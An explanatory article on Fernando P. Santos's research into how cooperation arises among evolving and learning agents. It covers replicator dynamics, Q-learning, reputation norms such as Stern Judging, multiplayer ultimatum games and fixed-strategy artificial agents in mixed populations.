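# Fernando P. Santos on how learning agents come to cooperate

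## Santos's question and the two ways of modelling adaptation

Fernando P. Santos is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam who studies when cooperation arises among agents that pursue their own interests and change their behaviour over time. He finished his doctorate at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon in 2018, working with Jorge Pacheco, Ana Paiva and Francisco C. Santos, who shares his surname and is still a frequent co-author. He then went to Princeton on a fellowship to work with the ecologist Simon Levin. In Amsterdam, Santos leads the Prosocial Dynamics Lab. In 2024 the Dutch research council NWO gave him a grant to study reputation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error alongside each other. The project starts from the premise, stated in the university's announcement of the award,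 that artificial agents will probably face the same dilemmas of cooperation that humans evolved to solve.

Santos set out his programme in *Dynamics of Cooperation and Conflict in Multiagent Systems* (2023), a one-page summary of a talk at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. He wants to trace how the rules and incentives of single encounters produce the long-run behaviour of a population. His examples are how reputation systems affect cooperation, how a few agents with hard-coded strategies can keep a population fair, and how recommendation algorithms contribute to polarization. He treats AI both as a means of engineering cooperation and as a source of better techniques for simulating agents that adapt. His interest in engineering cooperation dates back to his years in Lisbon, when Paiva, Santos and Santos, in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* (2018), imagined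 machines that encourage people to help one another. In *Prosocial dynamics in multiagent systems* (2024), an article for *AI Magazine* that extends the 2023 talk, he asks how AI can enable cooperation where helping is socially desirable but individually costly, and how to design incentives for systems of learning agents.

Santos also co-wrote *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), a perspective article in the journal *PNAS*, with Barfuss, Flack and 11 others. It argues that two research communities have complementary weaknesses. Complex systems scientists write small models in which "cooperate" is a ready-made action. They can often derive the exact conditions under which cooperation spreads, but their agents are very simple. Multi-agent learning researchers place agents in rich environments where they have to discover how to cooperate, but the resulting simulations are computationally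 demanding, noisy and hard to interpret. Wolfram Barfuss designed and carried out the research and Santos shared in the writing, so the article presents a view he shares with his co-authors. The division also fits Santos's own papers fairly well, since some use evolutionary models and others use simulated learners. Whether a result from one kind of model should carry over to the other depends on some mathematics that is older than either article.

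### A game in which helping costs

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The simplest example is the donation game. One agent may pay a cost c to give another a benefit b, where b is greater than c. Let two agents face that choice at the same moment, each deciding whether to help the other, and take b = 3 and c = 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
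|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Agent defects** | b = 3 | 0 |

Each number is the payoff to the agent on the left, and "defect" is the usual word for declining to help. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing, but an agent that defects saves exactly c whatever its partner does. The benefit b doesn't affect this saving, because an agent's own choice never affects whether it receives b. This constant saving is particular to the donation game. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Tuyls and Nowé (2005) use as an illustration in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

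### Copying the successful

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. In biology, this happens because organisms with those strategies have more offspring. In models of people or machines, it usually happens through imitation, which doesn't require agents to understand the game. An agent compares its earnings with another agent's and tends to adopt the other's strategy if the other earns more.

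For a very large population the process reduces to the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Write x(i) for the share of agents playing strategy i and f(i) for what that strategy earns in the present population:

dx(i)/dt = x(i) · [f(i) − average payoff]

With only cooperators (share x) and defectors (share 1 − x), this simplifies to

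dx/dt = x(1 − x) · [f(C) − f(D)]

The factor x(1 − x) appears because individuals change strategy only by copying someone who uses the other one. Change is therefore fastest in an evenly mixed population and stops in a uniform one. In the donation game a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx, so the difference in the bracket is always −c and cooperation can only decline. With c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 99% to 50% after about 4.6 units of time and to 1% after about 9.2. Raising b from 3 to 300 doesn't change these times, because b cancels out of the difference.

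Defection is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group playing differently cannot displace it. If a small fraction ε of cooperators enters a population of defectors, the defectors earn bε and the cooperators earn bε − c, so the cooperators dwindle. Universal cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, since a single defector among cooperators earns c more than its neighbours. It is still a resting point of the replicator equation, because when every agent cooperates there is no defector to copy and the population does not change. Tuyls and Nowé therefore warn against reading every resting point as a prediction. The resting points worth attention are those to which the population returns after a small disturbance, and an evolutionarily stable strategy is always one of them.

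Imitation also requires strong assumptions. An agent has to see what others do and what they earn, and has to want what they want. Barfuss and colleagues point out that this makes imitation hard to apply when agents are in unequal positions. A poor agent gains little by copying a rich one whose payoffs come from being rich.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

An independent reinforcement learner copies nobody. It adjusts its behaviour from its own actions and rewards only, without modelling the others. A standard rule for doing so is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the reward of each action a in each situation s. After acting, it receives a payoff r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

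Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the surprise: what the agent got, plus what it now expects from its best action a′ in the new situation, minus what it had expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise goes into the new estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much the future counts. If there is only one situation, as in a donation game that repeats without memory, the look-ahead term drops out and the rule becomes

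Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [r − Q(a)]

An agent with α = 0.1 that valued defection at 1 and has just earned 3 by defecting will now value it at 1.2.

The agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the higher estimate, it might never find out that the other had become better. Under softmax exploration, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is called the temperature. When T is near 0, the agent almost always takes the action it rates higher, and when T is very large, it picks at random.

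Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best behaviour for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, given enough experimentation and a suitably shrinking learning rate. The proof doesn't apply when several agents learn together, because each agent's payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others are changing too. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the common practice of treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their behaviour is fixed, which it isn't while they learn. Predicting where a group of learners ends up therefore requires a different method from the single-agent proof.

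### One equation for both

That something turns out to be a close relative of the replicator equation. The derivation is short for an agent with two actions. Let x now stand for the agent's probability of cooperating. Softmax exploration ties x to the two estimates:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = [Q(C) − Q(D)]/T

Next, make the learning steps so small that the luck of single encounters averages out. Each estimate then drifts smoothly towards the action's true average payoff, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and the gap Q(C) − Q(D) drifts in the same way towards the true payoff gap f(C) − f(D). Rewriting that drift in terms of x gives

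dx/dt = α · x(1 − x) · { [f(C) − f(D)]/T − ln(x/(1 − x)) }

The part with the payoff gap is the replicator equation again, up to a constant that sets the speed. The new part is the logarithm, which is negative when x is below one half and positive when x is above it, so subtracting it always pushes the agent back towards an even mixture. Yang, Basanta and Piliouras, in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), interpret the two parts as selection and mutation in a population, and as exploitation and exploration in a learner. A whole population with its mix of strategies corresponds to one learner with its mix of actions, so two agents learning against each other correspond to two populations.

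Others discovered the connection that Santos uses. Tuyls and Nowé credit the economists Börgers and Sarin with first linking reinforcement learning to the replicator equation, in 1997, for a simpler learning rule. Karl Tuyls and colleagues extended the link to Q-learning in 2003, the year in which Sato and Crutchfield published a similar result. In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Tuyls fixed a mismatch between the derivation and ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so the estimate for an action taken one time in a hundred moves, on average, a hundred times more slowly than the derivation assumes. Their frequency-adjusted version divides each update by the probability of the action, which evens out the speeds. Garrido-Merchán accordingly lists the equation as exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, in the limit of small steps, and approximate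 for ordinary Q-learning.

Now put the donation game into it, with c = 1. The payoff gap is −1 whatever the partner does, so the learner comes to rest where ln(x/(1 − x)) = −1/T:

| Temperature T | Long-run cooperation, learner | Long-run cooperation, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0% |

Even in a game this simple, then, a stable state and a learned state can differ. The learner at T = 1 correctly estimates that cooperating earns one point less than defecting, but it still cooperates 27% of the time because its choice rule keeps trying the worse action. A cooperation rate from a simulation of learners therefore means little until one knows how much cooperation exploration alone would produce. The rate also depends on the units of payoff. If every payoff is multiplied by five, the learner at T = 1 behaves as the one at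 T = 0.2 did, while the replicator equation follows the same path, only faster. Exploration plays the role of mutation, so an evolutionary model with plenty of mutation would also keep some cooperators alive. The contrast in the table is due more to exploration than to any deep difference between copying and learning.

Besides blurring an outcome, exploration can change which outcomes are stable. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, like drivers settling on a side of the road. The replicator equation has two stable states, everyone left and everyone right. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out how many resting points the learning equation has at each temperature, and their condition puts the threshold for this game at T = 0.5. Below that temperature the learners settle on one side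 or the other, while above it the only resting point is for each agent to choose left or right with equal probability. They also found games with a single Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by departing alone) in which learners can get stuck somewhere else, but only at intermediate levels of exploration. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the players' strategies cycle forever under the replicator equation, but any amount of exploration brings them to rest.

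### Where the correspondence fails

The derivation requires small learning steps, but simulations often use large ones. With α = 1, an agent's estimate of an action is the last payoff that action brought. Suppose the agent last cooperated with a cooperator, earning 2, and last defected against a defector, earning 0. It now rates cooperation above defection, based on payoffs from two different partners, and at T = 0.2 it will almost certainly cooperate next time. The smooth equation averages out such accidents, but they matter in practice. Barfuss and colleagues cite earlier work by Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which the randomness of real learning made cooperation considerably more likely than the deterministic equations implied.

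The replicator equation describes an infinite population, so it can be inaccurate for small ones. In a group of twenty imitators, for example, chance can spread a losing strategy to every member. A simulation with fifty learners corresponds, by the translation above, to fifty populations evolving against one another, and a single x describes it only while all fifty agents stay alike.

The two ways of modelling adaptation differ most consequentially when agents face more than one situation, because an action can then affect later situations as well as the immediate payoff. Barfuss and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. Contributing to a common good lowers an agent's immediate payoff, as in the donation game. Each agent that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse. After a collapse, both agents lose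 5 points per round, and the chance of recovery is only 1% per round. Barfuss and colleagues ran deterministic learning equations that allow for several situations, using 250 random starting points for each value of the discount factor γ. When γ was below about 0.7, the agents always learned to defect, and when it was above about 0.85, they always learned to cooperate. Between those values, the outcome depended on the starting point. No agent copied, punished or rewarded another, and the immediate incentive to defect remained throughout.

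Reputation creates several situations too, since an agent may treat a partner in good standing differently from one in bad standing, and its choices affect how others treat it later. The mathematical details of how agents update their behaviour then begin to affect outcomes. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) reports early results from the doctoral project funded by Santos's Dutch grant. With the game and the rule for assigning reputations held fixed, frequency-adjusted updates and random updates made it easier for the agents to reach cooperation.

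## Evolutionary models of reputation, bargaining and artificial agents

Defection wins the plain donation game because what an agent gives never affects what it receives. Reputation links the two. If agents know how others have behaved, they can help those with a good reputation and refuse the rest, so an agent that avoids the cost c of helping now may lose the benefit b later. Cooperation sustained this way is called indirect reciprocity, because the return for helping comes from a third party. In his best-known papers, Santos studies which rules for assigning reputations make it work.

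### From an act to a reputation

Each encounter in these models involves three agents. A donor decides whether to help a recipient while an observer watches. The observer applies a social norm, the rule that turns the donor's act and the recipient's current reputation into a new reputation for the donor. The news spreads, and the next agent to meet the donor acts on it. With two acts and two reputations there are four cases to judge, so four bits (1 for good, 0 for bad) specify a norm completely, and 16 norms are possible. Four of them recur throughout this work:

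| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Simple Standing** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shunning** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Image Scoring** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the Stern Judging norm in *Stern-Judging*; this is Francisco Santos, not Fernando. The agents' strategies are simpler than the norms. An agent can help everyone, nobody, only those with good reputations (making it a "discriminator"), or only those with bad reputations.

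The norms differ only in how they judge actions toward people with bad reputations. Suppose Bruno refuses to help Carla, who is in good standing, and so becomes bad. Ana, a discriminator, then meets Bruno and refuses him. Under Image Scoring the observer looks only at Ana's act, so Ana becomes bad too. The next discriminator refuses Ana and becomes bad in turn. With b = 5 and c = 1, Ana would have done better to help Bruno. Helping would have lowered her payoff by 1 but kept her reputation good, which would be worth 5 the next time she needed help from a discriminator. Image Scoring therefore favors those who help indiscriminately, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. Under Stern Judging, Ana keeps her good reputation when she refuses Bruno, and she also avoids losing the 1.

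When errors occur, the difference is visible even if every agent is a discriminator. Let A be the chance that a discriminator is in good standing after meeting a good recipient, and B the chance after meeting a bad one. The long-run share of agents in good standing is then B/(1 − A + B). Suppose 8% of attempts to help fail, observers record the wrong reputation 1% of the time, and agents misread a reputation 1% of the time. The share is about 90% under Stern Judging and 91% under Simple Standing, but only 16% under Image Scoring and 9% under Shunning, because under the last two norms a discriminator who meets a bad recipient almost always ends up bad.

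### Small populations

Those error rates come from Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), who asked in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* which norms would work in communities the size of a hunter-gatherer band. Earlier theory mostly assumed infinite populations. In their model, reputations change faster than strategies, so for any mix of two strategies they compute how often each type of agent is in good standing, and from that what each type earns. Strategies then spread slowly by imitation. An agent copies another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns and β sets how strongly that difference affects copying.

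New strategies appear so rarely in this model that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population therefore spends nearly all its time with every agent using the same one of the four strategies. For every pair of strategies, the method gives the probability that one will spread from a single agent to a whole population using the other. By luck alone, this probability would be 1/Z in a population of Z agents, or 2% when Z = 50. These probabilities determine how long the population spends in each uniform state, and hence the average share of encounters that end in help.

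Stern Judging produced the most cooperation at every population size tested, from 5 to 130. Simple Standing came close only in the larger populations. It is lenient, and when everyone is in good standing, discriminators behave just like agents that help everyone, so indiscriminate helpers can drift in and defectors can follow. Occasional mistakes help because they create a few bad reputations and give discriminators an edge. Under Shunning, discriminators resist every newcomer, but most discriminators are in bad standing, so they mostly refuse to help each other. A seemingly cooperative strategy can therefore be evolutionarily stable yet yield very little cooperation, which a test of stability alone would miss.

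Under Stern Judging, the population spends about half its time as discriminators, who help only the "good", and the other half helping only the "bad". It cooperates in both states, because when agents help only the "bad", everyone has a bad reputation and keeps it by helping others who have one. The labels are arbitrary, and Stern Judging is the only one of the norms that sustains cooperation whichever label the agents choose to help.

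### How complicated a norm needs to be

Sixteen norms is a small set, and more complex norms might sustain cooperation better. Santos, Santos and Pacheco tested this in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (*Nature*, 2018). They let norms also depend on the donor's current reputation and the recipient's previous one. This gives 16 cases to judge instead of four, and therefore 2^16 = 65,536 possible norms. Agents can choose among 2^8 = 256 strategies.

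They measured a norm's complexity by writing the condition for a good reputation as briefly as possible in a standard format, using "and", "or" and "not", and then counting the terms. Image Scoring needs one term ("helped"). Simple Standing needs two ("helped, or the recipient is bad"). Stern Judging needs four ("helped and the recipient is good, or refused and the recipient is bad"), and the most complex norms need 32. For each norm, they simulated 50 imitating agents with b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 1%.

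Stern Judging brought cooperation above 90%, and none of the more complex norms did better. Only about 0.2% of the 65,536 norms, or some 130, passed 90%, compared with about 2% of the 256 norms that ignore the recipient's past. Simple Standing, a leading norm in earlier studies, no longer performed well once agents could choose from more strategies. Santos and colleagues found that under the successful norms, donors earn a good reputation by helping someone who is good now and was good before, and lose it by helping someone who is bad now and was bad before. Stern Judging is the simplest norm that fits this pattern, while Simple Standing violates its second half.

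The search was exhaustive within its space, which makes the result unusually solid for a simulation study, but the result still depends on what the space contains. The modeller imposes the same norm on every agent in a run, whereas *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, a later critique of such models, notes experimental evidence that norms vary from person to person. The field has not settled on Stern Judging either. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, saw no consensus even on how to judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation, and proposed leaving the refuser's reputation unchanged.

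### Fair offers to a group

Santos has used the same tools to study fairness. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a resource to a responder, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The multiplayer version has one proposer and N − 1 responders. The proposer offers a fraction p, each responder accepts if p is at least their personal minimum q, and the offer stands if at least M responders accept. The proposer then keeps 1 − p and each responder gets p/(N − 1). In a group of five, an equal split means offering 80%, which gives everyone a fifth. Purely rational players would offer almost nothing and accept it, whatever N and M are.

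In *Evolutionary dynamics of group fairness*, Santos, Santos and colleagues (2015) introduced the multiplayer ultimatum game with a population of imitators and found that requiring more acceptances raised offers considerably. Errors in imitation could raise fairness further. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016) then replaced imitation with individual learning in *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games*. They simulated 50 agents using Roth-Erev learning, in which higher payoffs from an action make an agent more likely to repeat it. Offers again rose when more responders had to agree. Larger groups received lower offers when one acceptance was enough, but higher offers when acceptance had to be unanimous.

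The two kinds of model agree on the effect of the decision rule, which is reassuring because their agents adapt in different ways. The learners' high minimum demands, though, are not strong evidence of fairness. In large groups these demands rose towards 0.5, which is also the average demand of an agent that picks at random. Santos and colleagues attribute the rise to weak incentives, because a responder that shares an offer with twenty others loses so little from a rejection that it hardly learns to lower its demand. These high demands lead proposers to offer more, but they largely reflect a failure to learn.

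Offers also depend on who meets whom. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2017), in *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks*, placed 1,000 agents that learn by imitation on networks and found higher offers where the same agents kept meeting in several groups. One demanding responder can then block most of an unfair neighbour's offers, whereas in a random network it takes a different objector in each group. Bloembergen and Santos, in *Moderate Responder Committees Maximize Fairness in (N×M)-Person Ultimatum Games*, let groups of proposers bargain with groups of responders. With no rule for choosing the responders, average offers fell to about 1%. Choosing moderately demanding responders worked best. Choosing the least demanding kept the deals unfair, and choosing the most demanding led to so many rejections that everyone lost.

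### Agents that never change their minds

Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) brought people into the picture in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*. They asked 400 online participants, 100 for each condition, what they would offer and what they would accept:

| Group size | Acceptances needed | Average offer | Average minimum demand |
|---|---|---|---|
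| 5 | 1 | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 26.5% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 35.4% | 23.4% |

The stricter rule raised offers in both group sizes, as the models predict, but a rise in demands was clear only in groups of five. The offers were fairer but still not fair, since a proposer who offers 35.4% to nine people keeps 64.6% and leaves each of them about 4%.

The second half of the paper presents a model with no human participants, in which agents imitate one another and choose among three strategies. Pro-social agents offer and demand 60%, asocial agents offer and demand 10%, and generous agents offer 60% but accept 10%. In a population of 100 playing in groups of ten, asocial agents take over unless the rule requires eight or nine acceptances. When the researchers hard-coded ten agents to always be pro-social and required only five acceptances, more than 80% of the population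 was pro-social in the long run.

Santos and colleagues give two reasons: there are more pro-social agents to copy, and responders refuse more of the asocial agents' offers. The first probably matters more. When low offers pass, an asocial agent earns only 0.05 more per game than a pro-social one, and at the model's selection strength an agent copies someone who earns 0.05 less with probability 49%, so earnings barely affect copying. Ten agents that others copy, and that never copy back, will then gradually convert the population even if no responder ever refuses an offer. The researchers got similar results at half and at double that selection strength, but earnings barely affect copying there either. If earnings strongly influenced whom people copied, the ten agents would depend much more on refusals, and because blocking an offer takes five of nine responders, ten agents in a hundred can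 rarely block one by themselves.

### Artificial agents with reputations

Alexandre Pires, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, has extended the idea to indirect reciprocity. In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) add fixed-strategy agents to a population of imitators who stand in for humans. A small fraction of discriminating machines produced high cooperation at benefit-to-cost ratios so low that defection prevailed without them. The effect was stronger when everyone always regarded the machines as good. Machines that always defected undermined cooperation, and machines that always helped had no effect on it. The last result makes sense under imitation, because a machine that helps everyone raises every strategy's payoff by the same amount and leaves the gap between defectors and the rest unchanged. A discriminating machine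 can narrow that gap because it helps only those in good standing.

Like the earlier work on norms, the 2024 model assumes that agents meet at random, that errors are rare, and that reputations are public, so all agents hold the same opinion of any given agent.

In *Picky Losers and Carefree Winners Prevail in Collective Risk Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2020) studied how players choose partners in groups of humans and robots. The players faced a collective-risk dilemma, a group game in which everyone risks a large loss unless contributions reach a threshold. They found that the strategy that prevails is to be choosy about partners after a loss and relaxed about them after a win, rather than choosy after every game.

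Public reputations are harder to do without, but they depend on someone reporting how others behaved. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018) found in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* that when reporting has a cost, only two norms can sustain cooperation, and both require agents to anticipate whether others will report.

### When opinions are private

A more damaging objection is that people form their own opinions of each other, and these opinions differ. Suppose Ana thinks Bruno is bad and refuses to help him, while an observer thinks Bruno is good. Under Stern Judging, the observer judges Ana bad for a refusal she thought was justified. Others then refuse to help Ana, and observers who think Ana is good judge them bad as well. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma.

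A short calculation shows how bad it gets. Take a large population of discriminators under Stern Judging, and let g be the chance that one agent thinks well of another. A discriminator's act looks right to an observer when the two agree about the recipient, which happens with probability g² + (1 − g)². If observers make a mistake with probability e, the next value of g is

g′ = (1 − e) · [g² + (1 − g)²] + e · 2g(1 − g)

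If everyone starts in good standing and e is 1%, g is 99% after one round of judgments, 93% after three, 77% after five and 50% after eight, where it stays. A lower error rate only delays this, because the equation has no other resting point for any error rate between 0 and one half. At g = 50%, a reputation carries no information. A defector also looks good to half the observers, those who think the recipient is bad, so it receives as much help as a discriminator and gives none. With public reputations and the same 1% error rate, g would have stayed at 99%.

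Some solutions restore agreement directly, either by letting agents gossip until their opinions converge or by pooling many opinions into one score, as online marketplaces do with ratings. Pires and Santos (2025) propose another solution in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*. In their model, each agent keeps its own opinions and sometimes meets an artificial agent with a fixed strategy. Based on experiments by others, they assume that people judge a machine only by its acts, regardless of whether the recipient deserved them. They found that a small share of meetings with the machine was enough to raise cooperation under most norms and to make defectors easier to tell from cooperators.

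The equation above shows how this can happen. If one meeting in ten is with a machine that always helps, nearly everyone thinks well of the machine, because people judge it by its acts. Nearly everyone therefore agrees that helping it is good and refusing it is bad. Among discriminators with 1% errors, the share of good opinions settles at 55% for a discriminator, up from 50%, and at 41% for a rare defector, down from 50%. With b = 5 and c = 1, the help that a defector loses is now worth slightly more than the cost it saves. Adding the same machine achieved nothing in the 2024 model, where opinions already agreed.

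That benefit depends on people agreeing in their opinion of the machine. If they disagreed about it as much as they disagree about each other, meetings with it would be no more informative than any others. Pires and Santos ran no experiments with people, but Santos's group has since begun to study reputation between children and robots in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025).

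## Simulated learners with reputations and group identities

An evolutionary model can show that a norm protects cooperation once agents cooperate, but not whether agents that learn only from their own rewards would come to cooperate. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, study the same game with an evolutionary model and a model of such learners. They also let agents and observers consider group membership.

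### Two groups and a double norm

The agents play the donation game with public reputations. They are split into a majority (90%) and a minority (10%) that are otherwise identical. A donor sees the recipient's reputation and whether the recipient belongs to its own group. Observers apply one four-bit norm to acts within a group and another to acts between groups, which gives 2^8 = 256 double norms. A strategy specifies whether to help each of four kinds of recipient, so each group can use any of 2^4 = 16 strategies, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 combinations of a double norm with a strategy for each group. Attempts to help fail 1% of the time, observers assign the wrong reputation 1% of the time, and b/c is 5.

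Smit and Santos measure cooperation as the share of encounters in which the donor helps. They measure fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so 1 means equality. A population in which nobody helps also scores 1, so a high fairness score means little when cooperation is low.

They tested every combination for evolutionary stability. If the majority always defects, the minority defects too, even among its own members, but a defecting minority doesn't lead the majority to defect. A rough calculation shows why. A reputation lasts until the agent's next act as a donor, and in that time the agent is a recipient once on average. If the majority never helps, a minority member can expect help only from its own group, which makes up 10% of the agents it meets. A good reputation is then worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the 1 an agent gives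 up to earn it. For a majority member facing a defecting minority, a good reputation is worth up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Strategies that ignore group identity cannot coexist with strategies that discriminate by group. If one whole group treats everyone alike, discrimination by the other group is unstable. But some discriminatory states are stable, including one in which the majority helps only its own members and the minority always defects. Two majority members meet in 81% of encounters, so this population would look very cooperative even though the minority receives no help.

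Even a biased norm can support cooperation that is both high and fair. For example, observers might apply Stern Judging within groups and the more lenient Simple Standing between them. The two norms differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad recipient. Agents that help the good and refuse the bad never intend to do that, so the bias doesn't affect them. All the best-performing double norms use Stern Judging or Simple Standing within groups and either one between them.

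### What the learners reached

Smit and Santos then replaced the stability test with a simulation of 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority. Both the learning rate and the exploration rate were 0.1. Each run lasted 250,000 encounters, and they ran each norm 50 times. The table shows results at b/c = 10, which should make cooperation easier. The "stable" columns give the most cooperative stable state, and the "learned" columns give the average over the runs:

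| Norm within groups | Norm between groups | Cooperation, stable | Cooperation, learned | Fairness, stable | Fairness, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Stern Judging | 97% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Stern Judging | Shunning | 97% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Stern Judging | Simple Standing | 97% | 61% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Simple Standing | Stern Judging | 97% | 13% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Simple Standing | Simple Standing | 97% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
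| Image Scoring | Image Scoring | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In theory, Simple Standing is as good as Stern Judging. With simulated learners, however, it did no better than Image Scoring, under which no cooperation is stable and the 10% that remains comes largely from exploration. Cooperation fell far less under Stern Judging. Smit and Santos write in the article's main text that learning affects Stern Judging very little, but the averages in their appendix show cooperation falling by a third. Those averages combine runs that reached high cooperation with runs that did not.

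The fairness score of the biased norm from the earlier example falls from 1.00 to 0.54 once agents learn, and the runs split about equally among three patterns of behaviour. The two halves of the norm judge help given to bad recipients differently, and this matters here because learners experiment and so sometimes give such help.

Agents' initial estimates matter more when cooperation is less profitable. Smit and Santos gave some agents initial estimates that favoured helping anyone in good standing, whatever their group. At lower values of b/c, Stern Judging led to cooperation only if enough agents started with these estimates.

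### Basins of attraction

A stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a population ends up there. Evolutionary stability concerns only small disturbances, so a state can be evolutionarily stable whether its basin is wide or narrow. Universal defection is stable under every norm, so under any norm some starting points lead to it.

The boundary between the two basins depends on d, the difference between the probability that an agent in good standing receives help and the probability that one in bad standing does. An agent that helps a good recipient gives up c and gains a reputation worth d·b, so helping is worthwhile only if d is greater than c/b. That threshold is 10 percentage points when b/c is 10, 20 when it is 5, and 50 when it is 2. Agents that start out acting at random help the good and the bad equally often, so d starts near zero and, by this calculation,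 below the threshold. Chance, or a group of agents that already discriminate, has to raise d above it.

The way these agents learn makes the crossing harder. A donor gains nothing when it helps, so Smit and Santos have recipients credit whatever they receive to their own last act as a donor. This is a sensible rule, because an agent's reputation also depends on its last act. But early on, help arrives regardless of reputation. With b = 10 and c = 1, an agent that helps once and then receives help raises its estimate for helping from 0 to 0.91, whereas one that refuses and then receives help raises its estimate for refusing from 0 to 1. The feedback is also patchy, since about half the time an agent is a donor again before it is next a recipient. Smit and Santos mention another possible cause, which is that their stability analysis lets reputations settle before any strategy changes, while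 their learners revise their behaviour as reputations are still shifting.

Stern Judging probably does better because, unlike Simple Standing, it sustains cooperation whether agents choose to help those labelled "good" or those labelled "bad". An early accident in favour of either label can therefore start cooperation under Stern Judging, whereas under Simple Standing the accident has to favour the "good". In Smit and Santos's runs, learners under Stern Judging ended up with both conventions.

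### From pessimism to a tipping point

Before Smit and Santos, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had also found that learners cooperate less than theory predicts. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, they gave ten Q-learners the Stern Judging norm in a game where both partners choose whether to help. At b/c = 10, the agents cooperated about 40% of the time. At b/c = 5, where evolutionary models predict 70% to 75%, the agents cooperated hardly more than under a norm that labels everyone bad. The researchers concluded that reputation turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem with a good and a bad equilibrium, and that learners usually reach the bad one.

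Impatience doesn't explain this failure. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) shows that when reputations are always visible and the discount factor exceeds c/b, learners can sustain cooperation under all of the "leading eight", a well-known set of norms with matching strategies. Anastassacos and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, far above the 0.2 required at b/c = 5, so their learners could have sustained cooperation, even though they rarely reached it.

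When Anastassacos and colleagues fixed 20% of the agents as permanent discriminators, the rest reliably learned to cooperate at b/c = 5. This share is also the threshold c/b from the calculation above, though the close match may be partly luck, since the learners also explore. They also tried rewarding each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This made agents more cooperative but didn't tell them which label to favour. Nearly 90% of the learned strategies depended on reputation, yet cooperation peaked at 75% because some agents helped the "good" while others helped the "bad". The two cooperative conventions of Stern Judging can therefore interfere with each other. With the copy-based reward, fixing only 5% of the agents as discriminators was enough to bring cooperation to at least 90%.

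In his doctoral project, Chiva Gil has since reported much better results without such help. In his simulations, 500 Q-learners reached cooperation under both Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but ended up defecting under the other norms he tested. Discriminators and defectors compete at first, and once enough agents discriminate, the population switches rapidly to cooperation. This switch takes fewer discriminators under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Whether the learners make the switch before defectors take over depends largely on the details of the learning algorithm.

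Chiva Gil presents this as a correction to both Smit and Santos and Anastassacos and colleagues. The correction is plausible, but his set-up differs from theirs in several ways at once. He used ten times as many agents as Smit and Santos, no groups, and a game in which both partners act. His agents also see their own reputation, whereas those of Smit and Santos see only the recipient's. This could matter a great deal, because an agent that can tell when it is in good standing can learn what that standing is worth. His results show that the 9% cooperation under Simple Standing is not a fixed property of the norm, but not whether learners would treat a minority fairly.

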